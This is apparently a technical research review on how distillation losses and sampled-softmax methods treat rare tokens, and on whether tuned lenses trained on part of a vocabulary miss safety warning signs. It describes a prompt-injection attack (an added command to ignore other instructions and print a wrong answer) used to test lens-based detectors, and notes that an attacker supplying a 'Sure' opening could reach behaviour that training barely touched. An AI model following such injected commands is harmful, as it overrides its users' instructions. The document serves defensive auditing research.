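Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's and doesn't specify whether it still uses 256 samples. DeepSeek avoids the problem by saving the teacher's activations.

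### When the student writes the training text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, usually with the reverse KL, and this changes which rare tokens the student can learn. Let $\rho(u) = \log\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}$, so that the reverse KL is $\sum_u q(u)\,\rho(u)$. When the logit $z_v$ changes, the softmax changes each probability by

$$\frac{\partial q(u)}{\partial z_v} = q(u)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - q(v)\big)$$

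where $\mathbf{1}[u=v]$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $q(u)\,\rho(u)$ with respect to $q(u)$ is $\rho(u)+1$. Multiplying the two and adding up over every token gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_v} = \sum_u \frac{\partial q(u)}{\partial z_v}\big(\rho(u)+1\big) = q(v)\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the same derivation. The whole expression is multiplied by the student's probability for the token, so it approaches zero as that probability does. The table shows the effect on token E, to which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.0001. A negative gradient raises the logit.

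| Student's probability for E | Gradient, forward KL | Gradient, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $+0.0099$ | $+0.046$ |
| $10^{-7}$ | $-10^{-4}$ | $-7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | $-10^{-4}$ | $-2 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The reverse KL is therefore better at suppressing a harmful opening that the student produces too often, and far worse at restoring one that the student has lost. This asymmetry is useful to a developer who wants a safe student, but an auditor who studies the student to learn about the teacher is likely to see too little of the teacher's rare harmful behaviour.

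In principle, the best student in both directions is one that matches the teacher exactly. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) describes the vanishing gradient as slowing learning rather than changing its final goal. In a training run of realistic length, though, a gradient of $10^{-11}$ is effectively zero, and E's probability would change only through the weights it shares with other tokens.

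### One sampled token at a time

Many on-policy methods score only the token $y$ that the student produced, which gives the gradient estimate

$$\rho(y)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v=y] - q(v)\big)$$

The estimate is unbiased because its average over the student's draws is exactly the gradient above, but Huang and Wei note that it has high variance. If the student gives E a probability of $10^{-7}$, it produces E on average once in ten million replies to the dangerous request. That one reply gives a gradient of −6.9, a very strong push upwards. The other replies move E's logit slightly, but *Look Before You Select* (2026) explains that this movement contains no information about how far E is from the teacher's value. Over a million replies, there is a 90% chance that the student never produces E and so never receives the correction.

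Unlikely tokens matter a lot to this kind of training when the student samples them. In a test on mathematics with Qwen3 models, *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that tokens with a low probability under the student contributed a disproportionate share of the total gradient size. This is consistent with the vanishing gradient, because a token's average gradient can be negligible even though the rare draw that includes it has a large effect. The result covers only tokens that the student sampled.

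Other on-policy recipes drop the tail deliberately. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), the loss covers only the student's 16 most likely tokens. E would be missing from that list because the student gives it too little probability, which is also why it needs correcting. *ResOPD* (2026) instead computes the head exactly and uses sampled tokens to correct for the tail. These corrections are rare and large, so the method calculates part of the correction exactly from the tail's total probability under each model. It samples only the remainder, which keeps the estimate unbiased and reduces its variance. But as with the ghost token, the total doesn't distinguish D from E, so telling them apart still depends on which tokens are sampled.

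### Can the forward KL repair on-policy training?

The direction of the KL and the source of the text can be chosen separately, and Cho and colleagues tested all four combinations. They wrote a document that assigned random codes to 64 keys. The teacher was a language model with the document in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. Because the codes were random, the student initially gave the correct ones very little probability.

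In the easiest setting, students trained with the forward KL learned nearly all the codes within 100 steps, whether the teacher or the student generated the text. Students trained with the reverse KL were still improving at step 400. When the codes used more possible symbols, each correct symbol became less likely under the student, and training with the reverse KL increasingly failed while the forward KL still worked. The source of the text made little difference to this failure.

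With longer codes, it also mattered whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text. If the correct code is ABCD and the student writes X first, every later position follows a wrong beginning, so the student gets no training on how to continue from A. At about the same overall difficulty, lengthening the code from 23 to 64 tokens caused forward-KL training on the student's text to collapse, while training on the teacher's text still worked well. The same problem could arise with harmful answers. If the student almost never begins with "Sure", on-policy training almost never covers what follows it, and an attacker who supplies that opening will reach behaviour that training has hardly affected.

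This experiment is strong evidence that the reverse KL neglects tokens to which the student gives low probability, but weaker evidence that the forward KL can restore a token like E. The teacher could read the codes, so it gave the correct symbols a high probability, which made the forward gradient on them large. The forward gradient on E never exceeds 0.0001 in the upward direction.

Estimating the forward KL from the student's own draws also brings back the noise. Each draw must be weighted by $p(v)/q(v)$. For E, that weight would be 1,000, and the student draws E only once in ten million replies. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) avoids these weights by summing exactly over the teacher's most likely tokens, but this leaves E out unless it is one of them.

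*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two directions give nearly the same gradient when the student is already close to the teacher. For rare tokens, this holds only if the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is near one. A student that gives E a probability of $10^{-7}$ and is otherwise accurate has a divergence of only about 0.0006 nats, yet the two gradients on E differ by a factor of about 145.

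They also prove that once training with the forward KL has converged, the student's average entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence, so a student that can't match its teacher spreads its probability more widely. The reverse KL usually has the opposite effect, and from their experiments they attribute the low entropy of on-policy students to this loss rather than to the text the students train on. This suggests that a forward-KL student is more likely to give the tail as a whole too much probability and a reverse-KL student too little, although we can't tell from entropy what happens to any particular token.

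Cho and colleagues' own solution switches between the two directions at each position. It measures the forward KL there, $\kappa$, and calculates a weight

$$w = 1 - e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how large a disagreement has to be. The closer $w$ is to one, the more the loss relies on the forward KL and the more often the next token comes from the teacher instead of the student. On questions about scientific papers, this raised a Llama student's score from 0.390 with standard on-policy distillation to 0.558. But $\kappa$ weights each token by the teacher's probability. At the start of a reply where the student has lost only E, $\kappa$ is about 0.0006, so unless $\tau$ is extremely small, the method will continue to use the reverse KL and the student's own text.

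## What has sampled-softmax research proved about bias?

Sampled softmax estimates the student's normalising sum from a few tokens, which usually biases the gradient, and longer training doesn't remove this bias. Researchers have proved which way of choosing the tokens removes it, and how quickly the bias shrinks as the sample grows. With simpler ways of choosing tokens, the method tends to push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down too hard. A small change to the formula can still lead to the right probabilities, but only under ideal conditions.

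### How the method works

Early neural language models had to run the network once for every word in the vocabulary. Bengio and Senecal (2003), in *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling*, proposed running it only for the word that came next and a few sampled others. The usual version now has four steps at each position:

1. Keep the correct token $x$ and its logit.
2. Draw $m$ other tokens from a *proposal* $r$, a distribution that is cheap to sample from.
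3. Subtract $\log(m\,r(v))$ from the logit of each drawn token $v$.
4. Compute the softmax and the cross-entropy as if these $m+1$ tokens were the whole vocabulary.

The third step makes a token count for more if the proposal seldom draws it. The estimated normalising sum is

$$\hat Z = e^{z_x} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{e^{z_{y_i}}}{r(y_i)}$$

Token $v$ appears in the sample $m\,r(v)$ times on average and adds $e^{z_v}/(m\,r(v))$ each time, so its average contribution is $e^{z_v}$. The average of $\hat Z$ is therefore $Z$. But the loss uses $\log \hat Z$, and the average of $\log \hat Z$ is lower than the logarithm of the average, $\log Z$, unless $\hat Z$ never varies. The gradient divides by $\hat Z$, which causes a similar error.

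Suppose the correct token has an exponentiated logit of 1 and the four other tokens have 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so $Z = 11$. If we draw one of the four uniformly, $r$ is 1/4 and the drawn token counts four times. The estimated sum $\hat Z$ is 33, 5, 3 or 3, which averages 11. But $\log \hat Z$ averages 1.83, while $\log 11$ is 2.40.

The gradient pushes each wrong token down by its estimated probability. The table shows the average push.

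| Exponentiated logit | Exact | 1 uniform draw | 10 uniform draws | 100 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.727 | 0.242 | 0.663 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.058 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.058 | 0.046 |

With one draw, the most likely wrong token gets a third of the push it should, and the two least likely get nearly four times what they should. Uniform sampling picks the most likely wrong token only a quarter of the time, and the push from a single draw can't exceed 1, so that token's average push can't exceed 0.25. When the method draws one of the two least likely tokens instead, the sum leaves out the most likely one, and the drawn token gets a probability of two thirds. The method also overestimates the correct token's probability, at 0.224 on average instead of 0.091, so it raises that token too weakly.

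### Which proposal removes the bias?

The bias disappears if we draw the wrong tokens in proportion to their exponentiated logits. In the example, the proposal probabilities are then 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Dividing each exponentiated logit by its proposal probability gives 10, so the estimated sum is 11 whichever token we draw. The average pushes therefore equal the exact ones, even with a single draw.

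Blanc and Rendle (2017), in *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Kernel Based Sampling*, credit Bengio and Senécal with showing that sampling wrong tokens from the softmax is unbiased, and prove that no other proposal is. In their proof, the correct token's estimated probability is $e^{z_x}/\hat Z$. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so this estimate is too high on average unless $\hat Z$ never varies. That requires $e^{z_v}/r(v)$ to be the same for every wrong token, so the proposal $r$ must follow the softmax.

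They confirmed this by training small models on news text with a 10,000-word vocabulary and on records of which YouTube videos people watched. With softmax sampling, the final quality didn't depend on the number of draws. With uniform sampling, it improved with more draws, but longer training didn't close the gap because the models were minimizing the wrong loss.

Softmax sampling is impractical because finding the probabilities requires $Z$, the sum that the method is supposed to avoid. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sampled Softmax with Random Fourier Features*, therefore worked out how much bias other proposals cause. Their bound depends on how much the ratio $e^{z_v}/r(v)$ varies between wrong tokens. For one uniform draw in the example, the ratios are 32, 4, 2 and 2, while the wrong tokens' true sum is 10. The bound contains three measures of this mismatch:

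- The variance of the ratio measures how noisy the estimated sum is. Here it is 162.
- The largest difference between any two ratios measures the worst mismatch. Here it is 30.
- The typical distance between a ratio and the true sum, counting likely tokens more, is 19.

The first two limit how far the average gradient can be above the exact one, and the last limits how far it can be below. All three are zero for softmax sampling. For any other proposal, the main terms of the bound are proportional to $1/m$, so doubling the number of draws roughly halves them. In the table, the excess push on each unlikely token likewise falls from 0.013 with ten draws to 0.001 with 100.

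A thousand draws can still be far too few when the vocabulary is large and a few tokens hold most of the probability. Suppose the vocabulary is Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the student gives the head tokens A, B and C their usual probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and B is the correct token. A thousand uniform draws include each of A and C less than 1% of the time. The estimated sum is therefore usually about 0.3 of the true sum, and training pushes an unlikely token such as E down more than three times as hard as it should.

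### Samplers that follow the model

A better proposal roughly follows the model's current probabilities and takes little compute. An early attempt, *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, adjusted the proposal during training. According to Blanc and Rendle, it used a second, simpler model built from counts of short word sequences.

Blanc and Rendle use the trained model's own logits instead, and draw token $v$ with probability proportional to $100z_v^2+1$. Unlike the exponential, a quadratic lets the sampler store one summary for a group of tokens and use it to find the group's total weight in any context. The sampler splits the vocabulary in two, picks a half with probability proportional to its total weight, and repeats this on the chosen half until one token is left. Quadratic sampling needed 10 to 100 times fewer draws than uniform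 sampling to match the full softmax. However, a quadratic gives a logit of −5 the same weight as one of 5, so they changed the model to compute its probabilities from the absolute values of its logits.

Rawat and colleagues approximate the exponential itself with randomly chosen sines and cosines, known as random Fourier features. This works if the model first scales its activation and output vectors to length one. With 1,000 features, the average squared error was a tenth of the quadratic method's with 65,536. With 500,000 classes, computing the loss took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 for the quadratic method and 32.3 for exact softmax sampling.

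*Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that groups tokens with similar output vectors. It approximates each vector by combining one entry from each of two small codebooks. To draw a token, the sampler picks a pair of entries according to the model's activation, then picks uniformly among the tokens that share the pair. For uniform sampling, the paper's bound on the gradient bias grows exponentially with the largest logit. For this sampler, the bound grows with the largest part of a logit that the codebooks fail to capture, which is much smaller if the codebooks approximate the vectors closely.

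The researchers trained small language models with 20 draws per position. The table shows the models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, on two collections of text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Sampler | Penn Treebank, LSTM | Penn Treebank, transformer | WikiText-2, LSTM | WikiText-2, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 109.2 | 143.8 | 123.3 | 180.8 |
| Uniform | 160.0 | 181.6 | 211.5 | 259.5 |
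| Word frequency | 139.8 | 166.4 | 171.7 | 218.4 |
| Quadratic | 143.2 | 179.2 | 162.4 | 273.8 |
| Random features | 145.6 | 189.1 | 232.1 | 278.9 |
| Two codebooks | 117.8 | 147.3 | 132.3 | 180.9 |

The codebook sampler removes most of the damage, and nearly all of it in the last column. The comparison is probably unfair to random features, which did worse than uniform sampling in three of the four tests. Chen and colleagues used 32 random features by default and found random-feature sampling extremely sensitive to its temperature setting. Rawat and colleagues had earlier used 1,024 features and beaten both uniform and quadratic sampling on Penn Treebank. Perplexity is also an average, so it is weak evidence about a token like E.

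### Can a biased gradient lead to the right probabilities?

With the usual formula, the biased gradient leads training to the wrong final probabilities. Suppose that in some context one word comes next 90% of the time and four others come next 2.5% of the time each. A student that minimizes the sampled loss gives each of those four a probability of 0.7% with one uniform draw and 2.3% with ten.

A different version of the loss fixes this. It draws from the whole vocabulary, including the correct token, and subtracts $\log r(v)$ from the correct token's logit as well as from the others. In the same example, the student learns exactly 2.5% for each of the four words, even with one draw.

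*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proves that this works in general. If the correct token is shuffled together with the $m$ drawn ones, the chance that token $v$ is the one from real text is proportional to $p(v)/r(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the true probability that $v$ comes next. The loss trains the student to give these chances, and a student whose probabilities are correct gives them exactly. This argument holds for any number of draws.

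The proof assumes unlimited training text, a proposal that can draw every token, and a student that can represent the true probabilities. With few draws, the student may need much more text to reach the same accuracy. A student too small to represent the true probabilities can only approximate them, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will learn the same approximation as it would with the full softmax. Ma and Collins show that a related loss, which trains the student to classify each token separately as real or sampled, can fail unless the normalising sum is the same in every context.

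Recommender systems use a similar formula, called the logQ correction because papers often call the proposal $Q$. These systems often use the other items in a training batch as the random draws, so popular items are drawn more often. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* argues that the standard formula treats the correct item as a random draw even though it is always present. Its replacement formula leaves the correct item out of the sum and multiplies the loss by the estimated probability of a wrong answer.

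The researchers tested the new formula on more than 300 billion interactions from a music streaming service. The share of a user's next-day listening found in the top 1,000 suggestions rose from 43.1% to 46.2%, but the share found in the top ten fell from 7.6% to 7.0%. On two public datasets, the new formula did better than the old one in most comparisons, but not all.

Because these experiments used the same draws to estimate both the sum and the probability of a wrong answer, the new formula's gradient is algebraically identical to that of the four-step method above. Blanc and Rendle's theorem therefore still applies, and the new formula remains biased unless the draws follow the softmax. The older formula closely resembles the one that Ma and Collins proved leads to the right probabilities. Their proof is compatible with Blanc and Rendle's theorem because it concerns where training ends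 under ideal conditions, while the theorem concerns the accuracy of each training step. The music results suggest that real recommenders are far enough from those conditions for the accuracy of each step to matter.

### Does the method favour common or rare tokens?

Which tokens benefit depends on how often the method draws each wrong token and how much weight it gives each draw. *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces* (Rawat, Menon and colleagues, 2021) derives the loss that each combination of sampling and weighting approximately minimizes in classification problems with many labels. Weighting each draw by the inverse of its probability recovers the ordinary softmax loss. If the draws come from the training batch and all have the same weight, a wrong label's contribution is instead proportional to how common it is in the training data. Rare labels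 then get pushed down less, which helps because they are seldom the correct answer and so seldom get pushed up.

Experiments on image classification agreed with this. Among the standard combinations, equally weighted draws from the batch gave the best accuracy on rare classes. On a version of the CIFAR-100 image set with very uneven class sizes, they also beat training on every class. A weighting designed to favour rare classes improved accuracy on them further, but a loss that made the same adjustment using every class did slightly better. Rawat and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise that sampling adds.

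A method can be more accurate on rare labels and still get the probabilities wrong. It follows from Ma and Collins's result that if the method draws tokens in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, $f(v)$, and makes no adjustment, each logit settles at $\log(p(v)/f(v))$ plus a constant. If two tokens are equally likely in some context but one is 10,000 times as common in the corpus, the student will make the rarer one 10,000 times as likely as the other.

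The effect could therefore help or hurt safety. A token that is rare in the corpus, such as a fragment of a chemical name, would seem too likely. "Sure" is common in the corpus, so its probability after a dangerous request would be too low compared with that of less common words. A method that is good for rare labels in this research could thus make a harmful opening such as "Sure" harder to detect.

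### Skipping small gradients

The method of Wijmans and colleagues computes the sum exactly but skips small gradients, which causes a different error. They chose a threshold of $2^{-12}$ because they used bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so smaller contributions would probably be lost to rounding anyway. At most 4,096 tokens can have a probability above the threshold at any position, and in the models they tested, fewer than 0.02% of the vocabulary did.

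The method skips whole blocks of the vocabulary, so an unlikely token still gets its gradient if a likely one is in the same block. To skip as many blocks as possible, the software sorts the vocabulary by average logit, which groups together tokens that are usually unlikely. For 8,192 positions and a vocabulary of 256,000, filtering cut the time to compute the loss and gradient from 357 to 145 milliseconds.

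Sampled softmax with a uniform proposal lowers the scores of unlikely tokens too much, while filtering may not lower them at all, which explains the damage that Wijmans and colleagues saw in pretraining. They fixed this by restoring the output layer's full gradient, which raises the time to 313 milliseconds and doubles memory use.

Filtering could do more harm in distillation, where a token can need a large upward push even though the student gives it almost no probability. A filter based only on the student's probabilities could skip that push as well. Filtering by gradient size would keep the large pushes but still skip E, because the upward push on E is always below the threshold.

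### What carries over to distillation?

Research on sampled softmax mostly assumes one correct token per position, but in distillation the teacher gives every token a probability. The distillation gradient for token $v$ is $q(v) - p(v)$, where $q$ is the student's probability and $p$ is the teacher's. Estimating the student's normalising sum affects only $q(v)$, and sampling the target affects only $p(v)$. Methods such as Random Sampling Knowledge Distillation sample the target but compute the student's sum exactly, so they avoid the bias that comes from estimating it.

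If a developer does estimate the student's sum, the same problem returns, because the average of $1/\hat Z$ is still not $1/Z$. But in distillation, the teacher's own probabilities are a natural choice for drawing the sampled tokens. When the student matches the teacher, $e^{z_v}/p(v)$ then equals $Z$ for every token, so any draw gives the exact sum and the average gradient is zero. With uniform draws, the average gradient would usually move a student that already matches the teacher away from it.

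The teacher is a poor proposal when the student greatly overestimates a token. Suppose the student gives token E a probability of 0.1, the teacher gives it 0.0001, and they agree on the relative probabilities of the other tokens. With 50 draws from the teacher at each position, E is missing at 99.5% of positions and gets no downward push there. When E is drawn, its large weight makes it 96% of the estimated sum, but the push can't exceed 1, so it doesn't make up for the positions where E is missing. The average push is about 0.005 instead of 0.1, so training corrects the error about 20 times too slowly.

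The guarantee from Ma and Collins can also apply to distillation. If the teacher draws the "correct" token and the loss adjusts every logit for the proposal, the student with the lowest average loss matches the teacher exactly. This again requires a student that can match the teacher, which may not hold because most students are smaller.

Developers of language models can usually avoid these problems. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* notes that splitting words into smaller pieces shrank vocabularies enough to make the full softmax practical, while recommender systems still choose among millions of items. Computing the softmax's normalising sum block by block also avoids most of the memory use. If a distilled language model misses rare tokens, the cause is therefore more likely to be its training target than an estimated sum.

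## Do lenses trained on part of the vocabulary miss warning signs?

Lenses trained on only the most likely tokens are much less accurate in a model's early layers. This made little consistent difference in the safety tests researchers have run, but those tests mostly depend on likely tokens. A lens can also miss warning signs regardless of vocabulary size, because it is usually trained to match the model's final output, and a model may suppress a word before then.

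### What does a trained lens correct?

The logit lens, which is untrained, works only if earlier layers store information in the same form as the last one, and often they don't. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over ordinary text and compared the averages from the logit lens with those from the model's final layer. For most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model gave only 0.0068 bits.

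The tuned lens reduces this error by learning a matrix and a vector for each layer, together called a *translator*. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on about 66 million tokens. A translator has no parameters for individual tokens, so what it learns about "Sure" in contexts where that word is likely can carry over to contexts where it is unlikely. So in principle, a top-k lens could get rare tokens right even though its loss leaves them out.

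The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from OmniLens, a system that Pettyjohn and colleagues published in August 2026. A full translator for a model of width $d$ has about $d^2$ parameters, which becomes expensive with several translators in every layer. OmniLens restricts the matrix to

$$A = I + BC$$

where $I$ leaves the activation unchanged, $B$ has 64 columns and $C$ has 64 rows. For Llama 3 8B, this cuts the parameters by 96.9%. The researchers could then read the main activation that passes from layer to layer as well as the inputs and outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. This gave them 74 lenses for GPT-2 Small, 194 for Llama 3 8B and 482 for Llama 3.3 70B. The training text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They used about 262 million tokens for GPT-2, 82 million for the 8B model and 98 million for the 70B model.

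### How much accuracy does the shortcut cost?

GPT-2 is small enough to compare the shortcuts with exact training. The table shows the average divergence, in nats, between the model's final probabilities and the lens's probabilities on held-out text. Each of the 12 layers has its own lens, which reads only the main activation.

| Tokens in the loss | Final layer | All 12 layers | First four layers |
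|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top 256 | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top 512 | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.631 |
| Top 1,024 | 0.046 | 0.780 | 1.413 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled from the tail | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |
| Top 512 and 512 sampled from the tail | 0.067 | 0.649 | 1.073 |

At the final layer, top-k training was almost as good as exact training. In the first four layers, keeping 512 tokens raised the divergence from 1.02 to 1.63 nats. Doubling the number of tokens removed only about a third of that increase, while sampling half the tokens from the tail removed nearly all of it. The 0.61-nat increase is about what we would get by moving 46% of every head token's probability to the tail in the exactly trained lens.

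The likely cause is that this top-k loss rescales both sets of probabilities over the head, so it doesn't correct the total probability on the tail. Every translator starts as a logit lens, leaving the activation unchanged. In the last layers, the logit lens is already close to the model's output, so the tail needs little correction. In the early layers, the logit lens is much further off, and the loss can leave much of that error in place.

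The early-layer result held when Pettyjohn and colleagues retrained the 1,024-token lenses with three random seeds. The order of the methods stayed the same, and the standard deviation was at most 0.04 nats. Larger translators did not help. With as many parameters as a full translator, the top-512 lenses still had an early-layer divergence of 1.49, compared with 0.93 for exact training. The final-layer advantage of top-k over the sampled tail is less certain, because results for the sampled-tail lens ranged from 0.045 to 0.067 across seeds.

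Even for the largest model, the shortcut wasn't essential. With small translators, exact training of the 70B lenses took 35.5 GB of memory per graphics processor, and training with a sampled tail took 34.7 GB. The shortcuts matter more for long texts. With the 8B model, exact training ran out of memory at 4,096 tokens per text, while both shortcuts still worked.

These divergences show that top-k lenses misplace a lot of probability on ordinary text, but they don't measure the error on a token like E.

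### Which tokens reach the top of the list?

Pettyjohn and colleagues also compared each lens's ranking of tokens with that of a full-size tuned lens trained on the exact loss. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lenses put the tokens in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They calculated it over the tokens in the two lenses' top 100s. In the first four layers, tau was 0.335 for exact training, 0.243 for training with a sampled tail and −0.077 for top-k training with 512 tokens.

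The slightly negative score could mean that the two top-100 lists contain largely different tokens, rather than that the top-k lens reverses the order. If the lists have no tokens in common, each lens ranks all of its own tokens above all of the other's, so tau is about −0.5 even if the order within each list is random. The top-k loss could plausibly produce such different lists, because it doesn't stop tail tokens from rising into the lens's top 100 and pushing out tokens that an auditor should see. Exact training scored only 0.335, so even two exactly trained lenses agree only loosely this early in the model.

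Belrose and colleagues used another standard check, which tests whether changing an activation moves the lens's probabilities in the same direction as the model's. They weighted each token by the model's probability to reduce the influence of rare tokens, so a lens could pass this test and still respond wrongly on E.

### Do tuned lenses favour common words?

Even when trained with the exact loss, lenses mostly show common words in early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models reading Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third for the model's final output. The early layers may have little information beyond word frequency, or KL training may make the lens favour frequent words.

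Gupta and colleagues ran two tests to tell these explanations apart. First, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. Second, they trained a new lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut to a thousandth of its usual value. In early layers, "the" was still the new lens's second most frequent top prediction.

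This is good evidence that the training loss doesn't create the preference for common words. The second test also supports the idea that a lens can learn about a token from training on other tokens, although "the" is a special case because it is likely in so many contexts.

Neither test shows that the lens is accurate on rare tokens. A lens that always gave each token its average probability, whatever the text, would pass the first test perfectly. But it would give "Sure" the same probability after a dangerous request as after a request for a recipe. An early-layer lens may come close to this because the layers it reads haven't yet combined enough of the prompt. If so, a missing warning at an early layer is weak evidence that the model won't produce the word, whichever loss trained the lens.

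### Can the lenses still detect prompt injections?

A *prompt injection* is text that tries to replace a model's instructions with an attacker's. Belrose and colleagues used tuned lenses to detect one kind. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added command to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. Their detector worked in three steps:

1. Record the log-probability that the lens gives to each answer option at every layer.
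2. Fit a standard outlier detector to these numbers, using only normal prompts.
3. Score new prompts by how unusual their numbers are.

They measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. With the better of two outlier detectors, the tuned lens scored 1.00 on five tasks, such as judging film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. The logit lens scored between 0.61 and 1.00 on the same tasks.

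Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated this with their own lenses on ten tasks, including the five easy ones. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Lens | GPT-2, five tasks | GPT-2, all ten | Llama 8B, five tasks | Llama 8B, all ten | Llama 70B, five tasks | Llama 70B, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, no training | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.862 |
| Top-k | 0.998 | 0.836 | 0.998 | 0.903 | – | – |
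| Exact head, sampled tail | 0.997 | 0.834 | 0.997 | 0.893 | 0.997 | 0.889 |
| Full-size, exact loss | 0.992 | 0.846 | 0.997 | 0.898 | – | – |

Top-k training did no harm here, but the untrained logit lens did as well as an exactly trained one, so we can't learn much about the training loss from this test. Tasks that rely on knowledge, such as science questions, were harder for every lens, and on those, training the lens helped for the 70B model. On one set of science questions, the sampled-tail lens scored 0.80 and the logit lens scored 0.68. On another, they scored 0.67 and 0.56. The researchers didn't report results for a top-k lens on that model.

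The shortcut probably made so little difference because the detector uses only the first token of each answer option, and these tokens are likely to be in the head when a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Gupta and colleagues found that models usually move the valid options into the top ranks within the first half of their layers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the most likely tokens in classification tasks typically include a small set of variants of the answer labels. They expect far more missing values in open-ended tasks.

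Comparing answer options also hides the main error of a top-k lens. If the lens gives the tail too much total probability, the log-probability of every option falls by the same amount. This doesn't change the differences between the options, which show that the model is moving from one answer to another.

The attack also made its chosen word likely, changing the 8B model's answer to the planted option in 93% of examples on a typical task. Detecting that shift is very different from detecting a harmful opening that stays at a probability of 0.0001.

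### Can they find the right layer?

Lenses with top-k training did worse in a test of choosing the layer at which to correct a model's reasoning. Some questions require the model to work out an intermediate fact. For example, a question about a film's director requires knowing who directed the film. Pettyjohn and colleagues ran each question with and without the intermediate fact stated, and recorded the difference between the two activations at every layer. Adding this difference to the activation at one layer makes the correct answer more likely. For each lens, they chose the layer where stating the fact most increased the lens's probability for the answer.

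The table shows how much of the largest possible gain each choice achieved on Llama 3 8B. The researchers added the difference at two and four times its normal strength.

| Lens | Layer chosen | Gain at twice normal strength | Gain at four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact head, sampled tail | 19 | 100% | 61% |
| Full-size, exact loss | 22 | 77% | 59% |
| Top-k | Last | 82% | 34% |
| Logit lens | Last | 82% | 34% |

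The top-k lens led to the same choice of layer as the untrained logit lens, which fits the top-k lens's weakness in earlier layers. The choice also changed when the researchers retrained the top-k lens with different seeds. It was the last layer for two of the three seeds and layer 10 for the other, which gave only 20% of the possible gain. With the sampled-tail lens, the choice was always layer 18 or 19.

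But truncation can't be the whole explanation, because exact training did worse than top-k at twice normal strength, and the layer it selected also varied between seeds. At normal strength, the last layer was the best place to intervene, so the top-k lens's bias toward it would have been harmless. The questions were also ordinary factual ones whose correct answers weren't rare harmful tokens.

### Cutting the list a second time

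A person or program that checks only a lens's most likely tokens can miss others, even if the lens was trained exactly. Pettyjohn and colleagues used such a check to search for the parts of a model that promote toxic language. They gave the model 200 toxic comments, decoded the contribution of each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between positions), and counted how many of the head's 50 most likely tokens were on a list of toxic words. This count leaves out a toxic word in 51st place, even though its probability could be almost 2%.

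The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The last two columns show how much the toxicity of the model's text changed when the researchers switched off the 15 heads with the highest counts, or subtracted a "toxic" direction from the attention output of the layers containing those heads.

| Lens | Toxic words counted | Share from top five heads | Change, heads off | Change, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
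| Logit lens | 94,077 | 16% | −7.3% | −17.7% |
| Top-k | 24,641 | 20% | +0.4% | −27.8% |
| Exact head, sampled tail | 9,395 | 35% | −16.7% | −17.6% |
| Full-size, exact loss | 62,121 | 19% | −0.8% | −23.3% |

The same head was strongest under all four lenses, and under every seed of the three trained lenses, so truncation did not hide the most obvious signal. The total counts varied enormously, but the pattern does not suggest that top-k training hides toxic words. The top-k lens found more of them than the sampled-tail lens on the 8B model and fewer on GPT-2. Part of the variation on the 8B model arises because the full-size lens was trained on a different activation from the one it decoded here.

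There was also no single lens that worked best across the interventions. Switching off heads worked best with the sampled-tail lens, while subtracting a direction worked best with the top-k lens, though this also harmed the model's fluency most. These were single runs, and Pettyjohn and colleagues treat differences of a few percentage points as noise.

Finding toxic words in a component also doesn't show that the component causes the toxicity. In the 8B model, the types of component with the most visible toxicity tended to be worse places to intervene. Feed-forward outputs showed the least visible toxicity, yet changing them reduced the model's toxicity most.

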